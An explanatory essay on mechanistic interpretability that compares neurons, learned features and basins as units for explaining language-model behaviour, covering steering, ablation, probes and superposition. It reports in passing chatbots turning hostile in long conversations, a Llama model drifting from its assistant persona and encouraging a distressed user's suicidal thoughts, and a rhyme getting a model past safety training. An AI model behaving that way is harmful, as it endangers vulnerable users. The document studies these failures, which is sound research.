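# Explaining language models by neurons, features or basins

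## How a language model computes, and how researchers look inside it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Its developers design the training, but they do not write the procedure that the trained network follows, and they mostly do not know what it is. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out this procedure from the numbers inside the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) equates understanding a network with being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Any such explanation has to refer to parts of some kind, and researchers disagree about which parts to use. The main candidates are single neurons, learned features (patterns spread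 over many neurons) and basins (regions of states that a model settles into and tends to stay in).

Chatbots that turn hostile late in a long conversation are a useful case for comparing explanations by neurons, features and basins. In 2023 Microsoft capped conversations with its new Bing chatbot at five turns per session, explaining in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. Microsoft had written in an earlier post, quoted by GeekWire, that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing's replies could depart from the tone its designers wanted.

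In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) measured a similar drift. They gave ChatGPT five filmed arguments over parking spaces, turn by turn, and asked it each time for the most plausible next reply. They scored the replies for insulting constructions, rude words, use of "you" and length. The score rose by about one point every 15 turns, equivalent to adding one swear word, and ChatGPT eventually threatened to scratch someone's car. But it stayed milder overall than the people in the original arguments, and some of the rise may be accurate imitation, because the researchers had asked it for a plausible line in a human quarrel. OpenAI told Euronews that the conversations came from GPT-4o, which it no longer offers.

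Suppose a chatbot turns hostile at its fortieth turn. One explanation is that a few particular neurons fired and made an insult more likely. Another is that a learned feature, perhaps one that corresponds to quarrels, was active across many neurons at once. A third is that the conversation as a whole had entered a basin, a region that is hard to leave, so a friendly message from the user no longer brought it back. All three can be true of the same conversation, but an engineer would measure and then change different things depending on which explanation they used.

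### One token's path through the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). This section uses a simplified example from *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), the phrase "Michael Jordan plays".

The network first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector, or list of numbers, per token. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every later layer reads from and adds to. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, layer. If r is the residual stream, a the output of the attention layer and m the output of the MLP layer, then each block computes

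r(new) = r(old) + a + m.

The stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them removes it.

Attention layers move information between tokens, using several heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head computes a key, which works like a label, and a value, which is the content to pass on. For the current token, it also computes a query and compares it with the keys of the tokens so far. It then adds their values to the current token's stream, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. MLP layers work on one token at a time. In the example, an attention head carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan".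 The MLP layers there combine the two names and add what the weights associate with that person, such as playing basketball. Another head carries this information to "plays", the last token, where the network has to predict the next token.

After the final block, an unembedding matrix turns the last token's vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. "Basketball" should get a high probability. The system samples a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

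The weights stay the same throughout a conversation, so a chatbot that was polite at turn two and hostile at turn forty is the same function applied to a longer input. Attention carries information from earlier turns to the current one. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 attention links behind the prediction at token 101 (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers.

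### The gated neuron

A neuron, in the sense that matters here, is one hidden unit in an MLP layer. Many recent models, among them Llama, OLMo and Gemma, use gated neurons, which Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe in detail. Each has three fixed weight vectors. Two of them read from the residual stream. If x is the stream's current value after a rescaling step, then

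gate = w_gate · x

up = w_up · x

activation = σ(gate) · up

where the dot between two vectors means multiplying them entry by entry and summing the results. The symbol σ stands for a nonlinear function. In Llama it is Swish, σ(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), which stays close to z for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. With gate = 2 and up = 1.5, the activation is 1.76 × 1.5, or about 2.6. With gate = −3 and the same up value it is about −0.2, so the neuron is nearly off.

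The neuron then multiplies its third vector, w_out, by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. The output of the whole MLP layer is the sum of these contributions:

m = activation₁ · w_out₁ + activation₂ · w_out₂ + …

*Same Task, Different Circuits*, a 2025 study of models that handle both images and text, defines neurons in the same way. Because w_out is fixed, the context determines only how much of it the neuron adds and with which sign. If up were −1.5 in the example above, the activation would be −2.6 and the neuron would subtract w_out instead of adding it. A description of a gated neuron may therefore need two parts, one for each sign.

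Gerstner and Schütze give an idealised example of how a neuron's three vectors work together. The gate vector matches the expectation that a verb comes next, while the up and output vectors both match the word "review". When a verb is expected and "review" is already a candidate, the neuron adds more of "review". If a noun is expected instead, the gate is close to zero and the neuron adds very little.

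### Where the axes mean something

A vector can be written in many coordinate systems, so the particular numbers stored in a computer's memory may not deserve special attention. A basis, or set of axes, is privileged when the architecture treats those axes differently from others.

The architecture gives the residual stream no such axes. We can rotate every vector in the stream by some rotation R without changing the model's output, as long as we adjust the layers to match. We multiply each matrix that writes to the stream by R on the left, and replace each matrix W that reads from it with W R⁻¹. The reading layers then compute W R⁻¹ R x, which equals W x. Coordinate 512 of the stream could therefore have been any other mixture of coordinates.

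Inside the MLP layer, the choice of axes matters because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU, a simpler nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero, shows this most easily. Applied to the pair (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The axes also matter for gated neurons, because their σ and multiplication both work one coordinate at a time.

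Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the rotation argument on a real model after replacing its normalisation step with one that has no preferred axes. Random rotations changed the model's error far less than retraining with a different random seed did. The stream's axes are therefore arbitrary as far as the architecture is concerned, but training leaves some mark on them. In a typical layer of an ordinary trained model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tentatively attribute this to Adam, the optimisation algorithm used in training, which scales its updates separately for each stored weight.

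The choice of axes affects how many units are needed to explain a model's behavior. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B picks singular or plural verbs. The set was about 100 times smaller when they used the neurons' activations than when they used the coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs, which are those activations multiplied by a matrix. They suspect the reason is that the neurons form a privileged basis. Even in a privileged basis, a neuron may not have one readable meaning, because a model may store more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping their directions (the superposition hypothesis).

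### Reading activations and changing them

The simplest method is to record activations while the model processes text and see which passages activate a given unit most. To build a linear probe, researchers collect activations from labelled examples, say hostile and polite replies, and fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that the score w · x + b, where x is the activation vector, is positive for hostile replies and negative for polite ones. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues list this as an open problem, since probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

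Researchers intervene on a model's activations to find out what causes its behavior. Ablation replaces a unit's activation with zero or with its average over a dataset. Steering adds a vector to the activations x, usually a chosen direction v multiplied by a strength α, so that x becomes x + αv.

A small invented model shows the difference intervention makes. Two neurons, A and B, both have activation 3 when the user has been abusive and 0 when the user has been calm. Later layers don't use A. The log-odds of a hostile reply are B − 2, so the probability of a hostile reply is 73% after abuse and 12% otherwise. The user is abusive in half of all conversations.

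| Change to the model | Hostile reply after abuse | Hostile reply after calm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 12% |
| Set A to zero | 73% | 12% |
| Set B to zero | 12% | 12% |
| Set B to its average, 1.5 | 38% | 38% |
| Add 3 to A | 73% | 12% |
| Add 3 to B | 98% | 73% |

Probes on A and B both separate the abusive conversations from the calm ones without error, but only B affects the reply. An engineer could therefore use either neuron to detect abusive conversations, but changing A would not fix the model's replies. The table also shows that the two forms of ablation can give different numbers for the same neuron, so a reported effect means little unless the researchers say which replacement value they used.

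Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the activation of a single neuron by factors between 0 and 2. For most questions, this changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas. Multiplying an activation by α is equivalent to adding (α − 1) · activation · w_out to the residual stream, where w_out is the neuron's output vector. The intervention therefore steers the model along that vector, and a factor of zero is the same as zero ablation.

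A direction can involve many neurons. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions in 275 different roles and recorded the average activations for each role. They subtracted the average over the roles from the average for the models' ordinary assistant behaviour to get a direction. Projecting the activations onto this direction (taking the dot product with a vector of length one that points along it) gives a number for how assistant-like the model currently is. In a long conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in distress, that number fell over the turns, and the model ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. Keeping the projection within its normal range, which Lu and colleagues call activation capping, reduced the harm. This is evidence that the direction affects what the model writes, whereas the fall alone would only have shown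 a correlation.

A weakness of interventions is that they can push a network into states it would never reach by itself. Setting a neuron to zero may do this if the neuron is rarely near zero. Strong steering may do it too. When Lu and colleagues pushed models far from the assistant end of their axis, the models often took on a mystical, theatrical style. Moderate changes are therefore easier to interpret.

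### The three units defined

A neuron is one hidden unit in an MLP layer, and its activation on each token is a single number. A learned feature is a unit in a second, sparse model that researchers train on the first model's activations. One example of such a model is a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds those activations from a few active units in a large dictionary. A basin is the set of starting points from which a repeated process moves towards the same attractor, which is a state or set of states that the process then stays close to.

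Lu and colleagues found their direction by contrasting examples they had chosen, without using a second model, so it is not a learned feature in this sense.

The meaning of "basin" depends on what is moving. During training, the weights move. Within a single run of the network, the activations move, and *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that activations from real text sit in attracting basins as they pass through the layers. A conversation can also move, since each reply becomes part of the next input. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other on 20 topics, usually for 20 turns, and found that each model's debates ended in a region separate from those of other models. They call these regions "attractor-like basins", a looser use of the term, since it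 refers to where conversations end up rather than to all the places they could have started from.

Researchers can measure a neuron's activation on a single token, and a learned feature's too once the second model exists, but identifying a basin takes more work. If a chatbot turns hostile and stays hostile in one transcript, they cannot conclude that it was in a basin, because the user may have kept provoking it. They would have to start from many different openings, or interrupt the quarrel with friendly messages, and see whether the conversation still ends up hostile.

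## What makes one explanation of behaviour better than another

Two explanations of the same model can both look valid yet contradict each other. For example, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams who analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for it. The field has no agreed way to choose between such explanations, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common framework. Six standards are useful for comparing neurons, learned features and basins: faithfulness, completeness, prediction on unseen cases, usefulness for intervention, brevity, and gain over a simple baseline.

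### Faithfulness and completeness

These two standards apply to a circuit, a small set of connected units that supposedly accounts for some behaviour. Suppose the behaviour is choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". Arora and colleagues measure it by the logit difference m, which is the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. They ablate units by setting them to their averages, not to zero, and need four values of m:

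- m(full), for the whole model
- m(none), with every unit ablated
- m(circuit), with the circuit intact and everything else ablated
- m(rest), with the circuit ablated and everything else intact

The two scores are then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(full) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(full) − m(none))

In an invented example, the full model scores 4.0, the model with everything ablated scores 0.5, the circuit alone scores 3.65, and the model with the circuit removed scores 0.85. Faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 3.15 / 3.5 = 0.9. Completeness is (0.85 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.1. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

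Completeness detects backup mechanisms. If a model has two groups of neurons that can each pick the right verb alone, a circuit with only one of the groups gets a faithfulness of 1. But an engineer who ablated that circuit to stop the behaviour would fail, because the other group would still pick the right verb. Since removing the circuit changes nothing, its completeness score is also 1.

Both scores are ratios of averages, so they can hide large differences between sentences. A circuit that produced a logit difference of 7.8 on half the sentences and −0.5 on the other half would also average 3.65 and score 0.9, despite choosing the wrong verb half the time. Researchers also use the terms differently. The "completeness test" in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) replaces the activations outside the explanation, which is how Arora and colleagues measure faithfulness.

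### Prediction, intervention, brevity and baselines

An explanation can fit all the data it came from and still be wrong about the next case. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore separate accuracy, the probability that an explanation assigns to the data researchers used to build it, from fruitfulness, the probability that it assigns to data they did not yet have. The second test is more demanding when the new data differ more from the old. Arora and colleagues, for instance, used 300 pairs of sentences to choose their circuits for verb agreement and 40 other pairs to evaluate them, but all the pairs followed the same templates.

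Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, show the problem with an imagined translation model. In its training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine article "el" when it translates "the doctor" into Spanish. Researchers could label this neuron "doctor", in which case the model is biased, or "male", in which case it may not be, and they couldn't work out from the training data which label is right. They would need a sentence about a female doctor, or about a man with a different job. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise a similar worry about probes for truth. Such a probe may detect what experts widely believe rather than what is true, because the two largely coincide in the labelled examples.

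An explanation is useful for intervention if it identifies a change that fixes the behaviour without affecting the rest of the model. Lee and colleagues think many proposed features fall short of this because changing one often affects several behaviours at once, or works on one input and fails on a similar one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that the inconsistency may arise because a steering strength that suits one prompt can be too weak or too strong for another.

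An explanation has to be brief enough for people to understand, and a perfectly faithful circuit may be too large for that. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of brevity: the number of entities in an explanation, the length of its description in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank the units compared here differently. A circuit of 100 neurons and a circuit of 100 learned features have the same number of entities, but a full description of the learned features also has to include their vectors in the second model, each with thousands of numbers. The neurons' vectors are already part of the model under study. The explanation using learned features might still be shorter if each feature took a short phrase to describe and each neuron took a paragraph.

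The last standard is whether an explanation improves on a simple baseline. Suppose a monitor based on a learned feature catches 85% of the conversations that are about to turn hostile. If an ordinary classifier that uses only the text catches 90% with no more false alarms, the feature has not improved prediction. For steering, the obvious baseline is a prompt telling the model to stay polite. Arora and colleagues note that methods trained on labelled examples often beat sparse dictionaries such as sparse autoencoders. An explanation that performs worse than a baseline may still be true, but an engineer has less reason to use it.

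### Where the standards come apart

Real models also contain information that probes can decode but that barely affects behaviour. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes recovered three variables from models that match brackets, but removing the directions for two of them, depth and distance, had almost no effect on performance.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a less clear-cut version of this in Gemma 2 9B Instruct, an open model from Google. They gave it factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. They ranked features from a sparse autoencoder once by how closely each aligned with the weights of an existing probe for truth, and again by how much a small change in each would shift the model's answer. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Ablating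 features in both top 200s flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random ones. The gap was smaller, 10.5% against 5.9%, when they repeated the experiment five times with sets of 23 features.

Even removing the features that did affect the answer pushed the model towards "False" without making it more honest. In a test with 16 of these features, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy did not improve.

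Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, a 2025 study of image models that count objects, found that swapping some middle-layer activations between images changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from those activations.

Prediction can succeed even when the obvious causal explanation is backwards. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data equally well: accept any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or accept only those whose brackets are also properly nested. The rules give different answers for strings such as "))((", which the models had never seen. Models with attention heads that marked nesting errors on familiar strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the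 new ones.

Li and colleagues then erased the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Doing this to one type of head made the models worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected, but doing it to another type made them better. The presence of this second type predicted that a model would follow the rule, even though the heads themselves made it less likely to do so. An engineer who strengthened them to encourage nesting would probably have had the opposite effect. The same ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6%, so a test restricted to those strings would have suggested that the patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues found the correlation by comparing hundreds of models, but a company that wants to forecast how its one chatbot will fail has no such population to study.

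Steering can work without explaining anything, for a reason that is easiest to see in a tiny example. Suppose the hostility of a reply depends only on the sum of two activations, x₁ + x₂. Adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or (3, −2) to the activations raises hostility by exactly the same amount, although the three vectors point in quite different directions. More generally, let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the output changes with each activation. If n is a vector for which Jn = 0, then

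J(v + n) = Jv

and, for small changes, steering with v + n has the same effect as steering with v. If the behaviour is one score and the layer has 4,096 activations, the possible choices of n fill at least 4,095 dimensions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the problem persists across models, traits and ways of finding the vector. A successful intervention therefore shows that a direction affects the behaviour, and leaves open whether the model itself represents anything along it.

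### Cells or population states

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about the brain. The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, explains behaviour by particular cells and the connections between them. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it by the joint state of a large population of cells and how that state changes over time.

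A monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and looks left or right to report which way most of them are going. On a Sherringtonian account, some cells respond to leftward motion and others to rightward motion. They pass signals to further cells that add up the evidence, and the monkey moves its eyes once the total reaches a threshold. On a Hopfieldian account, the activity of the whole population is a point in a space with one axis per cell. The dots drive this point along a path towards a "left" or "right" region, and the decision consists in where the point ends up. Both sides accept that the cells and the population states exist, but they disagree about which explains the decision and which only explains how the brain implements it.

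The Sherringtonian view explains reflexes well but has more trouble with thought. People use the same movement to greet a friend and to call for help, and a dedicated circuit for every reason to wave would need a great many cells. However, some single cells are very informative, such as grid cells, which fire when an animal reaches points on a regular lattice in its surroundings. Hopfieldians reply that these cells get their role from the population around them.

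Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) brought the Hopfieldian view to language models in *Representation Engineering*. They classed most existing work on neurons and circuits as Sherringtonian and proposed treating representations, patterns of activity across many neurons, as the main unit of analysis. To read a concept such as honesty, they give the model contrasting prompts, record its activations and fit a direction to the differences. To control the concept, they change the model's representations, for example by steering along that direction. Increasing honesty this way raised a model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over its unaided answers. The assistant axis that Lu and colleagues later found is a direction of this kind.

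A fixed direction describes the population's state at one moment. Basins describe where a state goes next, so they correspond to the part of the Hopfieldian view that concerns movement. Learned features don't fit clearly into either the Hopfieldian or the Sherringtonian view, because each is a pattern over many neurons, but researchers connect them into circuits much as a Sherringtonian would connect cells.

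Zou and colleagues also argue that networks often keep working after researchers remove whole layers, which they consider incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. This seems too strong, because a network with several redundant circuits would also survive such damage. The completeness score is meant to detect this redundancy.

### Hendrycks's argument for working from the top down

Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of *Representation Engineering*, made the general case against bottom-up explanation with Laura Hiscott. The argument of Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, has four premises:

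1. Language models are complex systems. They have huge numbers of parts with many weak, nonlinear connections, and the whole has properties that a small group of its parts lacks.
2. Scientists make progress on complex systems by starting from high-level properties. Meteorologists do not follow every molecule in the atmosphere.
3. People can only grasp a short explanation, but the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes. Compressing them that far would lose the rare cases, which is often where the risks are.
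4. More than a decade of mechanistic work has produced no results that lasted.

They conclude that researchers should start from representations and put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability.

Compressing a model's behaviour into a short explanation loses detail, and this counts against top-down explanations at least as much as bottom-up ones. A single direction for honesty is a far shorter description than a circuit, and it leaves out more. A reader of *Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay that recommends physics as a model for the field, similarly argued that if a one-sentence rhyme can get a model past its safety training, then one variable averaged over millions of parameters cannot predict that failure.

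The track record up to May 2025 was poor in places. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention a months-long analysis of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, in which the neurons it identified worked less well when the task format changed slightly. But steering vectors, a main tool of representation engineering, also generalise poorly to new conditions, so brittleness is not a reason to prefer one level over the other. *SAE vs. RepE*, a forum reply to the essay, also points out that the two approaches are compatible.

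The remaining premise is about how science deals with complex systems. A common reply is that a high-level regularity only summarises what has happened under familiar conditions, and may fail under new ones without warning to anyone who doesn't know the mechanism behind it. A gas is a good test of both the premise and the reply.

### What a gas shows about levels

A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and nobody could track them. Nobody needs to, because the pressure P, volume V and absolute temperature T of n moles of gas obey

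PV = nRT

to a good approximation, where R is a constant. Heat a sealed container from 300 to 360 kelvin and the pressure rises by 20%, whichever molecules happen to be inside. This high-level law is short, it predicts new cases, and it tells an engineer what to change. By the standards above it is a better explanation of the pressure than a list of molecular collisions would be, just as Hendrycks and Hiscott's premise implies.

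Now take one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, which fills about 25 litres at atmospheric pressure, and squeeze it into a tenth of a litre. The law predicts 246 atmospheres. The real pressure is about 66, because much of the gas has condensed into liquid. The law fails because it ignores the volume of the molecules and the attraction between them, neither of which matters much when they are far apart. Someone who knew this would expect trouble at high density before running the experiment. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals added one term for each effect:

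(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

for one mole, where a reflects the attraction and b the volume of the molecules. With the usual values for carbon dioxide, this gives about 70 atmospheres.

So the reply is correct about new conditions, although the mechanism that helped here was very coarse. Van der Waals did not follow individual molecules either. He needed to know only that molecules take up space and attract each other, and the values of a and b come from measurements on the gas as a whole.

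A person could also have discovered the failure without any theory, by compressing the gas and reading the gauge. Friedman and Duede similarly recommend testing language models in many realistic contexts, while also using internal methods. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum essay, is more pessimistic about studying internals and suggests that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is generally to run it in the relevant environment. But testers only find failures in the conditions they think to try, and for dangerous behaviour they would like to know where to look.

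The analogy with gases is limited, which weakens the top-down case. Averages over gas molecules are so reliable because molecules of the same gas are interchangeable, whereas training gives each neuron its own weights. Arora and colleagues showed, using questions about state capitals, that steering a small set of neurons can be enough to change a model's answer. An average over a whole layer could easily miss such a change.

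*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence on whether causal knowledge helps under new conditions. Huang and colleagues tried to predict when a language model would answer correctly in five kinds of task. In one, the model had to say whether a price lay within a given range, and the new conditions included replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. They first located activations that carry a variable the task depends on, then copied these from a new prompt into other prompts. If the model still gave the answer it had given to the new prompt, they took this as a sign that the answer was correct.

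Under changed conditions, this method beat earlier ones that relied on the model's confidence or on probes placed without causal information. It improved the average AUC-ROC, the chance of ranking a random correct answer above a random wrong one, by 13.84%. Li and colleagues' bracket models show that a forecast can sometimes be accurate without the right causal explanation, but having that explanation helped on these more realistic tasks. Huang and colleagues' result favours knowing the cause of a regularity, but it doesn't imply that researchers must describe that cause neuron by neuron, because the variables they located were spread over many activations.

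## The single neuron as a unit of explanation

The neuron is the easiest unit to study. It already exists in the model, it has its own axis in a privileged basis, and it gives one number per token. Much of the field nevertheless turned away from it in the early 2020s, for roughly this reason:

1. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things.
2. Superposition explains why. The model stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping their directions, so it is largely arbitrary which concepts share a neuron.
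3. The neuron is therefore the wrong unit, and researchers must first recover the directions of the concepts themselves.

Anthropic (2023) accepted that the neuron is a network's most natural unit of computation, but concluded that it is not a natural unit for human understanding. In October and November 2026, researchers at the startup Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellowship programme challenged this argument.

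### Three concepts in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two activations and has to store three concepts, A, B and C, each of which is either present or absent. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other. The best the layer can do is to space them 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer stores the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. A later layer reads a concept by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that concept's direction and applying ReLU.

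| Concepts present | Stored vector | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the first row, B and C are absent but have readings of −0.5 because of interference. ReLU removes this error when only one concept is present. When two are present, their readings are half as large as they should be, and when all three are present, the information is lost.

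How well this arrangement works depends on how rare the concepts are. If each is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then at least one is present on about 3% of inputs and two or more on only 0.03%, so the readings are wrong on about 1% of the inputs that contain any of the concepts. If each concept is present half the time, the readings are wrong on 57% of those inputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks learn overlapping arrangements like this one when concepts are rare enough.

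The first of the two neurons has an activation of 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so it responds to all three concepts. Superposition therefore produces polysemantic neurons, but they can also arise without it. If a layer stores just two concepts, at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), they don't interfere because their directions are perpendicular, yet both neurons respond to both concepts. The forum essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two ideas. Finding a polysemantic neuron is thus only weak evidence of superposition.

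It also matters where superposition occurs. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, about 459,000 in all, and they all write to a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates. At most 4,096 vectors can be mutually perpendicular in that stream, so many of the neurons' output vectors must overlap. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models at or near full capacity compress concepts in the stream and not in the neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would create too much noise, which would probably not be worth correcting. Linsefors also points out that VPD, a method from Goodfire for splitting up a model's weights, found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If this argument is correct, superposition is real but does not count against the neuron as a unit of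 explanation.

### The cat-and-car neuron and GPT-2

The best-known polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that interpretability researchers used as a test case. It responded strongly to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard reading, given in the explainer *what are polysemantic neurons*, is that the neuron responds to two unrelated things. If it represented a shared property such as sleekness, other sleek things like snakes and ferrets should activate it too. According to the explainer, experiments showed that only cats and cars did.

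Individual neurons in language models seemed no easier to explain. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of each neuron in GPT-2 from passages that activated it. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on text from the description alone, and the researchers compared these predictions with the real values. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the descriptions captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. The same year, Anthropic had a person rate the neurons of a small one-layer model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

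A neuron can score low because it has no simple meaning, because the description was poor, or because the scoring was too strict. In 2023 nobody had a good way to tell these causes apart.

### Cammarata's rereading

Nick Cammarata helped make the InceptionV1 evidence famous and started the GPT-2 project at OpenAI. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026, he argues that he and others misread both kinds of evidence.

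*推翻一切！* ("Overturning Everything!"; Gao Yunyi, 2026), a Chinese news article about the essay, describes how Cammarata's team reached a new reading of neuron 4e:55. Researchers used to find out what a neuron detects by having an algorithm generate the image that activated it most. InceptionV1's training images include many cats and dogs, so the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur whether or not they were needed to activate the neuron. Cammarata's team forced the algorithm to stay close to the activations that real images produce, and also looked at what lowers the neuron's activation. On this evidence, the neuron detects V shapes. A fox's pointed face, a flame and the spray from a fireboat all activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels lower its activation.

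If so, the sleekness test failed because it tested the wrong shared property. A sceptic could object that people can find a shared property for almost any two things if they try hard enough. The best evidence against this objection is the flames and the fireboat, which nobody who thought of the neuron as a mixture of cats and cars would have expected. They would be stronger evidence if the team had predicted them before looking.

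The other classic example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to be superposition, with the network storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. Gao Yunyi summarises the new interpretation, in which the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera and feed into the circuits for both cars and dogs. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of the kind that superposition would require.

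Most of the seemingly arbitrary mixing in a neuron is what Cammarata calls recursive generalization. During training, the neuron adds new cases that are close to the ones it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, even though "do it yourself" does not contain "iy".

Recursive generalization differs from superposition in why a neuron responds to several things. New cases develop from old ones, so knowing half of what the neuron responds to is some help in guessing the rest, whereas under superposition it is almost none. But someone who has never seen the intermediate steps may still need two descriptions for the neuron, and would be just as surprised as under superposition when it fires on the second thing.

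#### Architecture as a cause

The last layers of InceptionV1 were the hardest to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture, which he says made the later layers "overflow". He rebuilt the model with newer design elements that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Where small versions have one neuron for many kinds of car, larger ones have separate neurons for particular cars.

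Gao Yunyi describes a more extreme test, in which Cammarata cut one of InceptionV1's earlier layers from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Superposition seems to predict that unrelated concepts would share the 10 neurons. Instead, each neuron had a readable but broader role, and one covered curves that ten neurons had previously divided up by angle. The test is less severe than it sounds, because overlapping only helps with rare concepts, as the example with A, B and C showed, and curves appear in nearly every photograph.

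Experiments on language models also suggest that a model's architecture affects how easy its neurons are to interpret. In 2022, Anthropic tried a different nonlinearity called SoLU. *Anthropic's SoLU Softmax Linear Unit*, a forum summary, reports that SoLU raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis from 35% to 60%, though it may have made some of the remaining features harder to find. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model that keeps only the strongest activations in its MLP layers. GPT-4o-mini described 100 neurons from this model, including one for planning verbs and one for the moral at the end of a story. It then used each description to sort 20 new examples, half of which activated the neuron, and was right 86.6% of the time.

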